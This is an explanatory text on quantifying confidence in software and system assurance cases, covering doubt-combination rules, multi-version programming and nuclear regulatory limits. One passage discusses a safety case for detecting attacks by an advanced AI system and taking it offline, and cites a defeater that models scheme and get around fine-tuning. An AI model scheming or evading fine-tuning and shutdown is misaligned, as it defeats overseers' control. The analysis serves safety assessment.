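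A similar argument applies to one system in two environments. Engineers can design a stress test with more of the classes of demand on which this system is known to fail most often, without changing the demands within each class. The system's pfd in the plant should then be no higher than in the test. If they know only that earlier products tended to fail on those classes, they can conclude that the pfd in the plant is no higher on average, but this particular system could fail more often on other classes. The two arguments sound alike in ordinary language, but Salako and colleagues found that such differences can greatly change how much confidence the old evidence supports.

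## Combining confidence across many claims

The 85% figure for the new system came from adding just two doubts. A full assurance case contains many more claims, each with some doubt, and a regulator wants to know how much confidence they justify in the top claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby use one example to compare several ways of combining confidence in claims. A parent claim has three subclaims, and assessors are 90%, 85% and 80% confident in them. In the formulas below, *c* is the confidence in a subclaim and *d* is the doubt, 1 − *c*.

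| Rule | Formula | Condition | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃), or 0 if this is negative | The parent needs every subclaim, and nothing is known about how they are related | 0.55 |
| Product | *c*₁ × *c*₂ × *c*₃ | The parent needs every subclaim, and they are independent | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | *c*₁ × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) | The parent needs every subclaim, and each builds on the ones before | 0.761 |
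| Weighted partition | *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + *w*₃*c*₃ | Each subclaim covers a separate share, *w*, of the possible situations | 0.865 |
| Diversity (product of doubts) | 1 − *d*₁ × *d*₂ × *d*₃ | Each subclaim supports the whole parent claim, and the doubts are independent | 0.997 |

The weights here are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. (The sum printed in Bloomfield and Rushby's table has 0.85 and 0.8 the wrong way round, which would give 0.86.)

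The assessors' beliefs about the subclaims are nearly the same in every row, but the sum of doubts gives a doubt about the parent 150 times higher than the diversity rule does. Which rule to use depends on why the author split the claim, and the diagram doesn't show that.

### When the parent needs every subclaim

If a parent claim follows from its subclaims together, it can be false only if at least one of them is false. The probability that at least one is false is at most the sum of the doubts, which is 0.45 in the example, so the assessors can be at least 55% confident in the parent. This holds however the subclaims are related. In the worst case, no two subclaims are ever false together, and the probability that at least one is false equals the sum of the doubts.

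The product gives a higher figure because independent subclaims will sometimes be false together. The conditional chain can give an even higher one, because each claim may be more likely to be true if the earlier ones are. In the example, confidence in the second subclaim rises from 85% to 89% if the first is true, and confidence in the third rises from 80% to 95% if the first two are true.

The protection system's case needs all its subclaims. Suppose the assessors have no doubt about the test log, and are 95% confident that the oracle is sound and 99% confident that the software in the tests is the software in the plant. For the assumption about the operational profile, an assessor or a specialist estimates the probability directly, say at 92%. Confidence in the sideclaim, that the list of conditions is complete, is 97%. The product is then

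0.95 × 0.99 × 0.92 × 0.97 ≈ 0.84

Adding the doubts gives 0.83. The two rules nearly agree when the doubts are small. If the test results support 95% confidence in the bound under these conditions, the assessors can be about 80% confident in the bound overall. The assumption is the largest source of doubt.

Whichever rule they use for the subclaims, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by the confidence in the sideclaim at every step. Assessors can also multiply by a factor for the strength of the reasoning. With 80% confidence in a single subclaim, 90% in the sideclaim and a factor of 0.95, confidence in the parent is about 68%. Assessors can leave residual doubts out of the calculation if they are negligible, or estimate the probability that the doubts will make no difference.

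### Taking a dangerous AI system offline

Barrett and colleagues applied the product and the sum of doubts to part of a safety case for an advanced AI system in February 2025. The case had to show that the system posed no risk from new kinds of cyberattack. Nobody can test a system's ability to carry out attacks that no one has thought of, so the argument relied partly on withdrawing the system quickly. The parent claim was that it would take at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the system offline. It had three subclaims:

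- **Detection:** monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- **Revision:** the company updates the safety case within five days of detecting the attack.
- **Removal:** the company takes the system offline within one day of the top safety claim becoming false.

A sideclaim stated that these activities follow one another without delay. Each subclaim also had its own evidence and its own sideclaim, and multiplying the two confidences gave these figures:

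| Subclaim | Given the evidence | Sideclaim | Confidence in the subclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revision | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Removal | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The product of the three results is about 22%. Including 80% confidence in the sideclaim about delays reduces it to 17%. The sum-of-doubts method gives zero confidence, because the three doubts (52%, 19% and 44%) total more than 100%. These figures therefore guarantee no confidence in the parent claim, but they don't show that it is false.

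No expert provided the 48%, 81% and 56%, although Bloomfield and Rushby later described them as estimates. Barrett and colleagues made up the inputs to illustrate the method. Elsewhere in the study, they asked a panel of 50 copies of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for probabilities to judge possible objections to the case.

The panel followed the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Each copy played one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points. Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 questions with already known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus. On these questions, the panel's probabilities were less extreme and better calibrated than the human forecasts.

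The panel then judged eight defeaters from a published template for this kind of safety case. For seven of them, it put the probability that the objection was right between 62% and 73%. One of the seven, at 67%, was that developers have incentives not to shut systems down, which bears directly on the removal claim. The panel gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the standard deviation for each defeater was four to seven percentage points. Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, because 50 copies of one model are likely to share the same mistakes.

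High confidence would be hard to reach even with better inputs. This part of the argument has seven components: three judgements about evidence and four sideclaims. Under either rule, assessors would need about 99.3% confidence in each component to have 95% confidence in the parent claim. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach that level for claims about what a company will do in future, and the full safety case is much larger.

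The calculation may be more useful for deciding what to work on. One defeater was that attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks in the past. If refuting it raised confidence in the detection evidence from 60% to 85%, confidence in the parent would rise from 17% to 25%. Refuting a defeater about pressure on managers to keep the system online might raise confidence in removal from 80% to 90%, and in the parent from 17% to 20%. These figures are invented too, but a team could compare two pieces of work this way.

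Barrett and colleagues were concerned that the three subclaims weren't independent, since the same budget and staff might support all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that multiplying the three probabilities is exact here because the subclaims form a conditional chain. The revision claim assumes that someone has detected an attack, and the removal claim assumes that the safety case no longer holds. Their reply is correct if the assessors estimated each probability assuming that the earlier stages had worked. If a staff shortage could delay both detection and revision, prompt detection is a sign that there is no shortage, so confidence in revision should be higher. An assessor who ignored this would underestimate the product.

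### When subclaims cover different situations

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the weighted partition with a system that faces two hazards. One subclaim covers the first hazard alone, another covers the second alone, and the last covers everything else, including both at once. The assessors think that these account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and are 90%, 95% and 80% confident in the subclaims. The weighted average is

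0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905

With 99% confidence in the sideclaim that the three parts are separate and complete, confidence in the parent is 89.6%.

This rule can be misleading when the parent claim is "all hazards are mitigated". That claim is true only if every subclaim is true, so its probability can't exceed that of the least probable subclaim, which is 80% here. If the weights are the shares of dangerous situations in which each subclaim matters, the 90.5% is the probability that the system will cope with the next dangerous situation. A plant operator may well want to know that, but then the parent claim has to be about the next dangerous situation rather than all hazards.

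### When different evidence supports the same claim

In the diversity case, the subclaims support the same conclusion in different ways. Suppose testing gives assessors 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives them 90%. If the doubts are independent, the combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, so confidence in the parent claim is 99.5%.

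Independence matters most when confidence is low. For two subclaims at 49%, the rule gives 74%, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the correct figure could be anywhere from 49%, if both methods eliminate exactly the same concerns, to 98%, if they have none in common. An assessor who can't justify independence can use the highest single confidence as a cautious estimate. In the example with three subclaims, that would be 0.9 instead of 0.997.

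The rule also gives too much credit if the assessors were confident before they saw any evidence. For example, they might already have been 90% sure that the program had no unreachable code. If testing alone would raise this to 95% and static analysis alone would leave it at 90%, their confidence after seeing both should normally be 95%. But the rule multiplies the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% to get 0.5%, which gives a confidence of 99.5%. The rule works only if each confidence measures the concerns that the evidence itself has eliminated.

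Multiplying by the confidence in the sideclaim can cause the opposite problem. If the assessors are 90% confident that the two methods are diverse enough, the result falls from 99.5% to about 89.6%, which is below the 95% from testing alone. Multiplying treats confidence in the main claim as zero if the sideclaim is false, but the assessors could still have 95% confidence from the tests. Allowing for this gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

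### Belief networks and theories of evidence

It is easy to choose a rule that overstates confidence. In the test-oracle example from the section on assumptions, Bloomfield and Rushby first averaged their confidence in the specification (99%), the test results (97%) and the assumed oracle (92%) to get 96%. These subclaims don't cover separate situations, and the argument needs all of them, so adding the doubts (1%, 3% and 8%) guarantees only 88% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the average ignores dependence between the subclaims, so they also built the belief network described in that section.

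They recommend such networks only for steps with complicated dependencies. Software can't generate a useful network from the argument, because the argument's diagram doesn't show which subclaims share a cause. A person has to work that out and then fill in the network's probability tables.

Other methods use Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets people assign belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. Suppose a blurred image of a traffic light justifies a belief of 0.5 in "red", 0.3 in "red or yellow" and 0.1 in "green", with 0.1 left for "any of the three". The belief in red is 0.5, and its plausibility, which is one minus the belief that the light is some other colour, is 0.9. The gap between the two represents what the observer doesn't know.

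Subjective logic similarly divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. Two assessors might both give a claim about the oracle a probability of 50%, one with no evidence and the other with strong but evenly balanced evidence, but the first assessor's opinion would contain much more uncertainty. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, from May 2026, proposes a way to carry such opinions through an entire argument.

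Bloomfield and Rushby think these theories are better suited to assessing evidence than to assessing the reasoning built on it. Researchers have proposed many rules for combining beliefs from several sources but haven't settled on one. Bloomfield and Rushby also object that such methods are used to judge an argument's logic, its objections and its strength all at once.

### Twelve methods and three counterexamples

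Graydon and Holloway's 2016 study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 methods. Five used belief networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, and one used weighted averages. Most of the papers proposing these methods showed only that the method gave a plausible result for the paper's own example. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example and then changed it to see whether the result remained plausible. They found counterexamples for nine methods. Two of the others had no worked example they could replicate, and the last method's example wasn't a suitable basis for a counterexample.

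Only two of the methods had been tested with people. In one experiment, 31 Master's students assessed arguments on a five-point scale. Their answers typically differed from the method's by about one point, but the researchers had used the same answers to set the method's parameters. In a survey about the other method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments of evidence more accurate, and eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway point out that nobody knows whether those experts could judge this.

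Three of the counterexamples are particularly relevant to the rules above.

**One weak claim among many.** If confidence is high in 19 of an argument's 20 subclaims and very low in the other, many methods still give high confidence in the parent claim. With a simple average, for example, 19 subclaims at 95% and one at 5% give 90.5%. If each subclaim is about a different hazard, the system could have a hazard that is almost certainly not under control, and confidence in the parent claim would be only slightly lower.

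The average confidence across subclaims depends on how many subclaims the author writes, and that number is arbitrary. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger one into ten subclaims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence.

One of the belief-network methods calculated confidence in a system's safety from an argument that covered each hazard on a list. The result was 89.46% with 85% confidence that the list was complete, 89.996% with 99.9% confidence, and 86.404% with 0.01% confidence. An assessor who was almost certain that the list was incomplete would therefore still be 86% confident that the system was safe.

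Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether a critical system should enter service.

### Judging soundness first

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that such arguments would never reach the calculation, because Assurance 2.0 requires a judgement of soundness first. Nobody would accept a subclaim with 5% confidence as true, so the assessment would stop until someone corrected the case. In the March 2026 version of their report, they maintain that the counterexamples don't affect their method.

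This reply works for the extreme figures in the counterexamples, but the assessors still have to decide how much confidence is enough to call a claim true, and Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 leaves such thresholds to its users. Suppose a project accepts claims at 80% confidence, and an argument has 19 subclaims at 99% and one at 80%. Every subclaim passes, and the average is 98%. If each subclaim is that one hazard is under control, and the parent claim is that all 20 are, the parent claim can't be more than 80% probable. The average still doesn't reveal the weakest subclaim, and the yes-or-no judgement only limits how weak that subclaim can be.

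Bloomfield and Rushby argue that numbers help reviewers find claims that assessors have accepted with less certainty than the rest. But a reviewer would have to check the figure for each subclaim, since the figure for the parent claim may not show the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product and the sum of doubts for general use, because both give low confidence in almost any large argument, but they still use them as warning signs. In this example, the sum of doubts gives 61%, which would prompt a closer look.

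They call the counterexample about the number of subclaims contrived. If someone divides a test campaign into ten parts, each part should justify less confidence than the whole campaign, so the average shouldn't rise much. That depends on assessors adjusting their figures sensibly, so tying the weights to risk is a more reliable protection. If the original two subclaims each have a weight of 0.5, the ten parts of the divided one should have 0.05 each, and the result stays at 72.5%. The counterexample applies to averages with equal weights, where dividing a claim gives it more influence.

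The hazard list doesn't need to be judged sound beforehand. Graydon and Holloway's example started with 90% confidence in the combined subclaims. Multiplying this by confidence in the sideclaim gives 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, 89.9% when it is 99.9% and 0.009% when it is 0.01%. The result now responds strongly to doubt about the list.

Assessors who judge soundness first therefore still need to choose a rule that fits the claim. A method that avoids the known counterexamples may still give inaccurate results. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with derivations and worked examples, while Graydon and Holloway wanted controlled experiments or historical studies. Such a study could test, for instance, whether about 90% of the claims that assessors rated at 90% confidence turned out to be true.

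### What practitioners think

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2025) interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 had negative views of numerical methods, five had no opinion or were unclear, and one was positive. Some doubted that anyone could reliably turn the varied information at the bottom of an argument into single numbers, and others doubted that the results would be trustworthy. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions about the probabilities the networks required.

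No more than two of the 19 mentioned any one of Assurance 2.0, belief networks or Dempster–Shafer theory as a way to gain confidence, so many of the critics may never have used the methods they distrusted. But their first objection applies to every rule in this section, because each rule needs an assessor to supply the initial probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves caution against relying on the absolute figures, and see more value in comparing two versions of an argument or finding where extra work would help most.

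## Bounds too strict for testing alone

The engineers can support a pfd below 10⁻⁴ with about 30,000 failure-free tests. If each simulated incident takes a minute, this takes about three weeks. Supporting a pfd below 10⁻⁹ at the same rate would take about 5,700 years.

In civil aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire life of all planes of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, so such failures can occur at most about 10⁻⁹ times per hour. The figure is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 planes over 30 years, and each plane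 has many critical systems.

Without other evidence, a failure-free test gives only an even chance that the system will run as long again without failing. Establishing an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours would therefore take about 115,000 years of testing, or more than a century with 1,000 copies on test at once. Regulators have still certified planes whose software must be this reliable. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry of the British Civil Aviation Authority, which certified the Airbus A320, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the plane's software.

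### Attempts to shorten the testing

Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system acts rarely. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission and assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second. Testing would then take 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, but 1.14 million years for one that receives ten inputs a second, as flight controls do.

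Engineers can also use a reliability growth model, which uses the times between past failures to predict how reliable repairs have made the program. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each repair achieves less than the one before. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for another program to the aviation requirement and found that the developers would have to remove 23 faults, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find.

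Prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed, but the claim then depends mostly on that evidence. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an assessor who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000 hours, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the tests begin. They expected that combining tests with evidence about the development process would help, but not dramatically.

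Computers are now much faster, and the assessment plans for a proposed British reactor, the UK EPR, included 50,000 simulated demands, ten times as many as for Sizewell B. Conservative Bayesian inference also lets assessors use a limited prior belief without inventing a full prior distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends that method but still concludes that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

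Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at the debate after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that their basic message still held. They wrote that, with more tests available, the limit is now often whether anyone can trust the test equipment and the oracle. They also said they had never proposed the fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ that other writers often attributed to them, because what engineers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required.

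### Why two channels at 10⁻² don't give 10⁻⁴

A protection system can have two separately developed channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. If each channel has a pfd of 10⁻² and they fail independently, the system's pfd is 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴. A few hundred tests of each channel would then replace 30,000 tests of the system. Without independence, the system's pfd could be anything from zero, if the channels never fail together, to 10⁻², if they always do.

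John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). In their experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the set was different for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them.

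Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, thoroughly tested program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. More than one program failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed together on two of these. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, more than one would have failed on only about 127 inputs. The difference was far too large to be due to chance, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

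Some pairs were much worse than the total suggests. One program failed 323 times and another 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input, but the second program failed on all 323 inputs on which the first failed. A two-channel system made from this pair would have been no more reliable than its better channel alone.

The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because the computer rounds numbers. When three points lie on a straight line, the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed occurred at both universities.

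The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of inaccuracy. Butler and Finelli report that other experiments confirmed the result. A second channel may still help, since several versions did better on average than one, though by less than independence would predict.

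Cost used to discourage the method too. Language models have since made programs cheap to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes new experiments with the method. Versions written by the same model could still share mistakes.

### Demands that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 why even separately developed programs might fail together. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) summarises the explanation, which is that some demands are harder to program for than others. If one channel fails on a demand, that demand is probably a hard one, so the other channel is more likely to fail on it too.

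Let the difficulty of a demand be the probability that a newly developed program fails on it. Suppose that 10% of demands have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest have a difficulty of zero. The average pfd of a program is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻². Two programs both fail on a hard demand with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so the average pfd of a pair is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻³, ten times higher than independence would give. In general,

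average pfd of a pair = (average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty

The variance is zero only if all demands are equally hard. Keeping the teams apart therefore isn't enough, because they still face the same problem.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Demands that are hard with one method may be easy with the other, so the pair could fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Povyakalo think it is debatable whether anyone can achieve this in practice, and unlikely that anyone could be certain they had achieved it for a particular pair.

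Testing can't easily show whether versions fail independently either. Butler and Finelli consider a system that takes a majority vote of three versions, each with a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. Suppose that two versions fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failures, and an engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would claim a system failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, when the true rate would be more than 300 times higher.

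### Conservative bounds for a pair of channels

Littlewood and Povyakalo met engineers who wanted to claim a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁶ for a real two-channel protection system by multiplying the channel pfds of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². The engineers accepted that the channels might not fail independently, but considered both figures so pessimistic that the result would still be conservative. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this uses pessimism about the channels to offset optimism about how they fail together, without measuring either.

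Their alternative asks the assessor for one more number: the doubt *d* that the channels are at least as good as independent. If the channel pfds are *a* and *b*, with *a* the smaller, the worst case has two parts. With probability 1 − *d*, the system's pfd is at most *ab*. With probability *d*, it could be as high as *a*, because a pair can't be worse than its better channel. The probability of failure on a random demand is therefore at most

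(1 − *d*)*ab* + *da*

For two channels at 10⁻² and a doubt of 10%, this is 1.09 × 10⁻³, about eleven times the figure for independent channels. For the real system, the same doubt gives 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶.

Failure-free tests of the complete system can lower the bound, but never below *ab*, so to claim 10⁻⁶ the engineers need channels whose product is smaller than that. With channels at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, an assessor with 10% doubt needs 43,667 successful tests, and one with 1% doubt needs 1,055. With channels at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², an assessor with 5% doubt needs no tests, but most of the work has gone into making one very good channel, which the two-channel design was meant to avoid.

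These numbers compare well with the three million tests that a pfd of 10⁻⁶ would normally require for 95% confidence. The comparison is not exact, because the new bound concerns failure on the next demand and not confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁶. The calculation also assumes that the channel pfds are known. The hardest input to justify is *d*. Littlewood and Povyakalo found engineers willing to say that they were 90% confident of independence, but exact independence is only one of many possible degrees of dependence, and there is little reason to expect it.

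### A second channel that may be perfect

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a case where multiplication is legitimate. Channel A is a normal, complex channel with a known pfd. Channel B is so simple that it may well be perfect. Then

P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ (pfd of A) × P(B is not perfect)

If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is imperfect, the worst case is that it fails whenever A does. The system then fails only if B is imperfect and the next demand defeats A. Whether B is perfect doesn't depend on which demand comes next, so the two probabilities multiply. This doesn't require assuming that the channels fail independently.

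For example, if A has a pfd of 10⁻² and the probability that B is imperfect is 1%, the probability that the system fails on a random demand is at most 10⁻⁴. A pfd of 10⁻² for each channel would not be enough to justify that bound.

Assessors don't know either number exactly. A chapter on the method, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, separates the true probabilities from what an assessor can know about them, and shows that the assessor's calculation still needs only simple arithmetic. However, one mistake could affect both numbers. If the requirements for both channels omit a type of accident, A and B will both fail on it. If the assessor gives such a mistake a probability of 0.1% and conservatively assumes that the system would then always fail, the bound rises from 10⁻⁴ to about 1.1 × 10⁻³, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake in the requirements.

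### From "developed to SIL 4" to "pfd below 10⁻⁴"

Another way to claim more than the tests show is to cite the development process. IEC 61508 recommends practices for developing software at each SIL, and its SIL 4 band lies below 10⁻⁴. An author might therefore argue:

1. The developers applied the practices recommended for SIL 4.
2. Systems developed with these practices nearly always have a pfd below 10⁻⁴.
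3. This system doesn't differ from those systems in any way that matters.
4. Therefore, this system's pfd is below 10⁻⁴.

The easiest premise to support is that the developers applied the practices. An independent assessor can check this from the project's records, though the check takes work.

The claim about other systems needs data on how such systems have performed, and very little exists. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still didn't agree on what a SIL allowed anyone to claim about a finished system. They also noted that nobody was collecting figures on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

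Even a perfect record would support only a modest claim. If a process has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor had no prior opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), according to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper. Ten successes give 92%, and 98 successes give 99%. Counting a past system as a success also requires evidence that its own pfd was below 10⁻⁴. A protection system with one demand a year won't produce that evidence in operation within a human lifetime, so each system in the sample would need its own 30,000 tests.

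No accepted measure of similarity exists, so people have to judge whether the new system resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini ask how similar building an automatic landing system is to building electronic flight controls. A familiar team using a familiar method might still meet a problem that did not arise in any of the earlier projects.

The argument also draws the wrong kind of conclusion. Most of the recommended practices aim to avoid faults, find them or prove that there are none. If they succeeded, the software would be perfect, which is a different claim from a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The same problem arises in aviation, where DO-178C sets only two more objectives for the most critical software than for the next level down, and nobody can say by how much those two reduce a failure rate. Rushby and colleagues think the extra objectives make more sense as grounds for greater confidence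 that the software has no faults. On this view, "developed to SIL 4" supports a probability of perfection, which assessors can combine with tests, but doesn't establish the bound by itself.

Evidence about the development process still matters. In their common position, which ONR publishes, international nuclear regulators start from the view that assessors can't rely only on verifying and testing the finished code, because the quality of specification, design and coding has an important effect on that code.

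### Certifying for a short period first

Rushby and colleagues suggest that regulators could initially ask for confidence in only about six months of operation by a small fleet, rather than in an aircraft type's whole life. If no failures occur, that experience supports confidence in a longer period with more planes. They believe this is roughly how certification already works in some industries, although the rules don't describe it that way.

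The gain comes from conservative Bayesian inference. With a 95% probability of perfection, *n* flights without failure guarantee at least a 96% chance that the next 10*n* will also be free of failures. Starting from 1,000 test flights, the stages could look like this:

| Failure-free flights so far | Flights in the next stage |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 11,000 | 110,000 |
| 121,000 | 1.2 million |
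| 1.3 million | 13 million |
| 15 million | 146 million |

Five stages are enough to cover more than 10⁸ flights. The risks of the separate stages don't keep adding up, because perfect software would not fail in any of them. The chance of completing every stage without a failure is therefore at least 95%.

But that leaves up to a 5% chance of a catastrophic failure, and much of that risk falls on the early passengers. In the worst case, the chance of a failure in the first 10,000 flights is 3.6%, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per flight. The aviation requirement allows about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ for a 90-minute flight. A first stage of only 100 flights would reduce the worst case to about 0.2% in total. Rushby and colleagues suggest regulators might want a probability of perfection above 99%.

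Staged certification also depends on someone recognising and reporting every relevant failure between stages, and a software update may mean that part of the earlier record no longer applies. One failure disproves perfection and removes the basis for the next stage, so the regulator should decide beforehand when to ground the fleet. Aircraft can stay in service after a serious failure, as the 737 MAX did between its first crash and its second.

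Littlewood and Strigini accept that regulators may set a weaker requirement for the start of a system's life. They want this presented openly as a decision about acceptable risk, so that nobody has to overstate the technical evidence to justify a stricter figure.

### Limits that regulators set

Some regulators limit what a case can claim for software, however good the evidence looks. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) tells British nuclear inspectors that 10⁻⁴ is the lowest pfd that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. The figure must be cautious, with 95–99% confidence. Without a strong enough justification, the limit is about 0.3.

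Between these extremes, the limit depends on the system's safety class, with class 1 the most important. ONR also states which IEC 61508 techniques it initially expects:

| Class | Techniques expected | Initially acceptable claim | Limit if the case meets all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

In each class, using the expected techniques initially supports only the weakest figure in the corresponding SIL band. A stronger claim needs more evidence, which ONR expects to come mainly from the quality of the development and from independent checks, with statistical tests in support.

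The guide also restricts how authors combine systems. If several less critical systems each reduce a risk a little, the combined probability of failure claimed for them in one accident sequence should be no lower than about 10⁻¹, because their software might fail together. If the most important safety functions need diverse systems and one of these is computer-based, at least one other should not use a computer. This avoids some of the shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson found, but the systems could still share a mistake in the requirements.

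ONR may accept a figure below 10⁻⁴ if software engineering improves. It also sometimes accepts a lower best estimate in a plant's overall risk model, where the aim is a realistic figure rather than a cautious one. The guide is due for review in December 2026. ONR is revising the broader safety assessment principles behind it, and nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) reports that ONR expects to publish the final version that month.

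ONR cites a safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) among its sources for the 10⁻⁴ limit. The risk formula in the IAEA's 2018 report on software dependability, used earlier, helps to explain why such a limit makes sense. If there is a 0.1% chance that the argument for a system is wrong, and the pfd would then be 0.1, this doubt alone contributes 10⁻⁴ to the chance of failure, however strict the claim.

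However, the amount of doubt varies between systems. Littlewood and Strigini consider it absurd to apply the same limit to every system, since a nuclear protection system may need only a few lines of code while air traffic control involves huge networks of software. A single limit is easier to defend as a regulator's rule than as a fact about software. It saves inspectors from arguing over figures that nobody can check, but it may deny credit to a very simple system with unusually good evidence.

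### Whether to put numbers on software at all

Some engineers would go further and give software no failure probability. Littlewood and Strigini describe respected practitioners who believe that nobody can produce a meaningful figure for design faults. These practitioners think that demanding one wastes effort and tempts people to deceive themselves, because a team that must show 10⁻⁹ and can't test for it will find some calculation that gives that figure. They want better methods of assurance that don't put a number on the result.

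Others argue that because nobody can demonstrate a bound of 10⁻⁹, aviation was right to certify software by its development process instead. Butler and Finelli, by contrast, saw only two honest options, to relax the requirement or to give up on establishing it by experiment, and found neither appealing.

Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone expresses it as a number. The critics and the defenders of current practice disagree about which methods make accidents rare enough, which is a question about frequencies. If a calculation shows that the evidence justifies little confidence in 10⁻⁹, Littlewood and Strigini regard this as a benefit, because the people deciding whether to use the system need to know it.

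The objection is strongest against a single figure that comes from a process label or from multiplying the failure probabilities of two channels. It is weaker against a bound stated with its confidence and assumptions, because a reviewer can challenge each of them. Leaving the number out is also a problem. A nuclear plant's risk model has to include the protection system, and omitting a figure for software failure amounts to assuming that the software never fails.

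## Claims about AI systems

Assessors of driverless cars count miles instead of demands, because a car makes decisions the whole time it is on the road, whereas a reactor protection system acts only on demand. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) treats each mile as an independent trial with the same small probability of a fatality. This probability replaces the pfd, and the formula for the number of tests stays the same.

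### How far a driverless car has to drive

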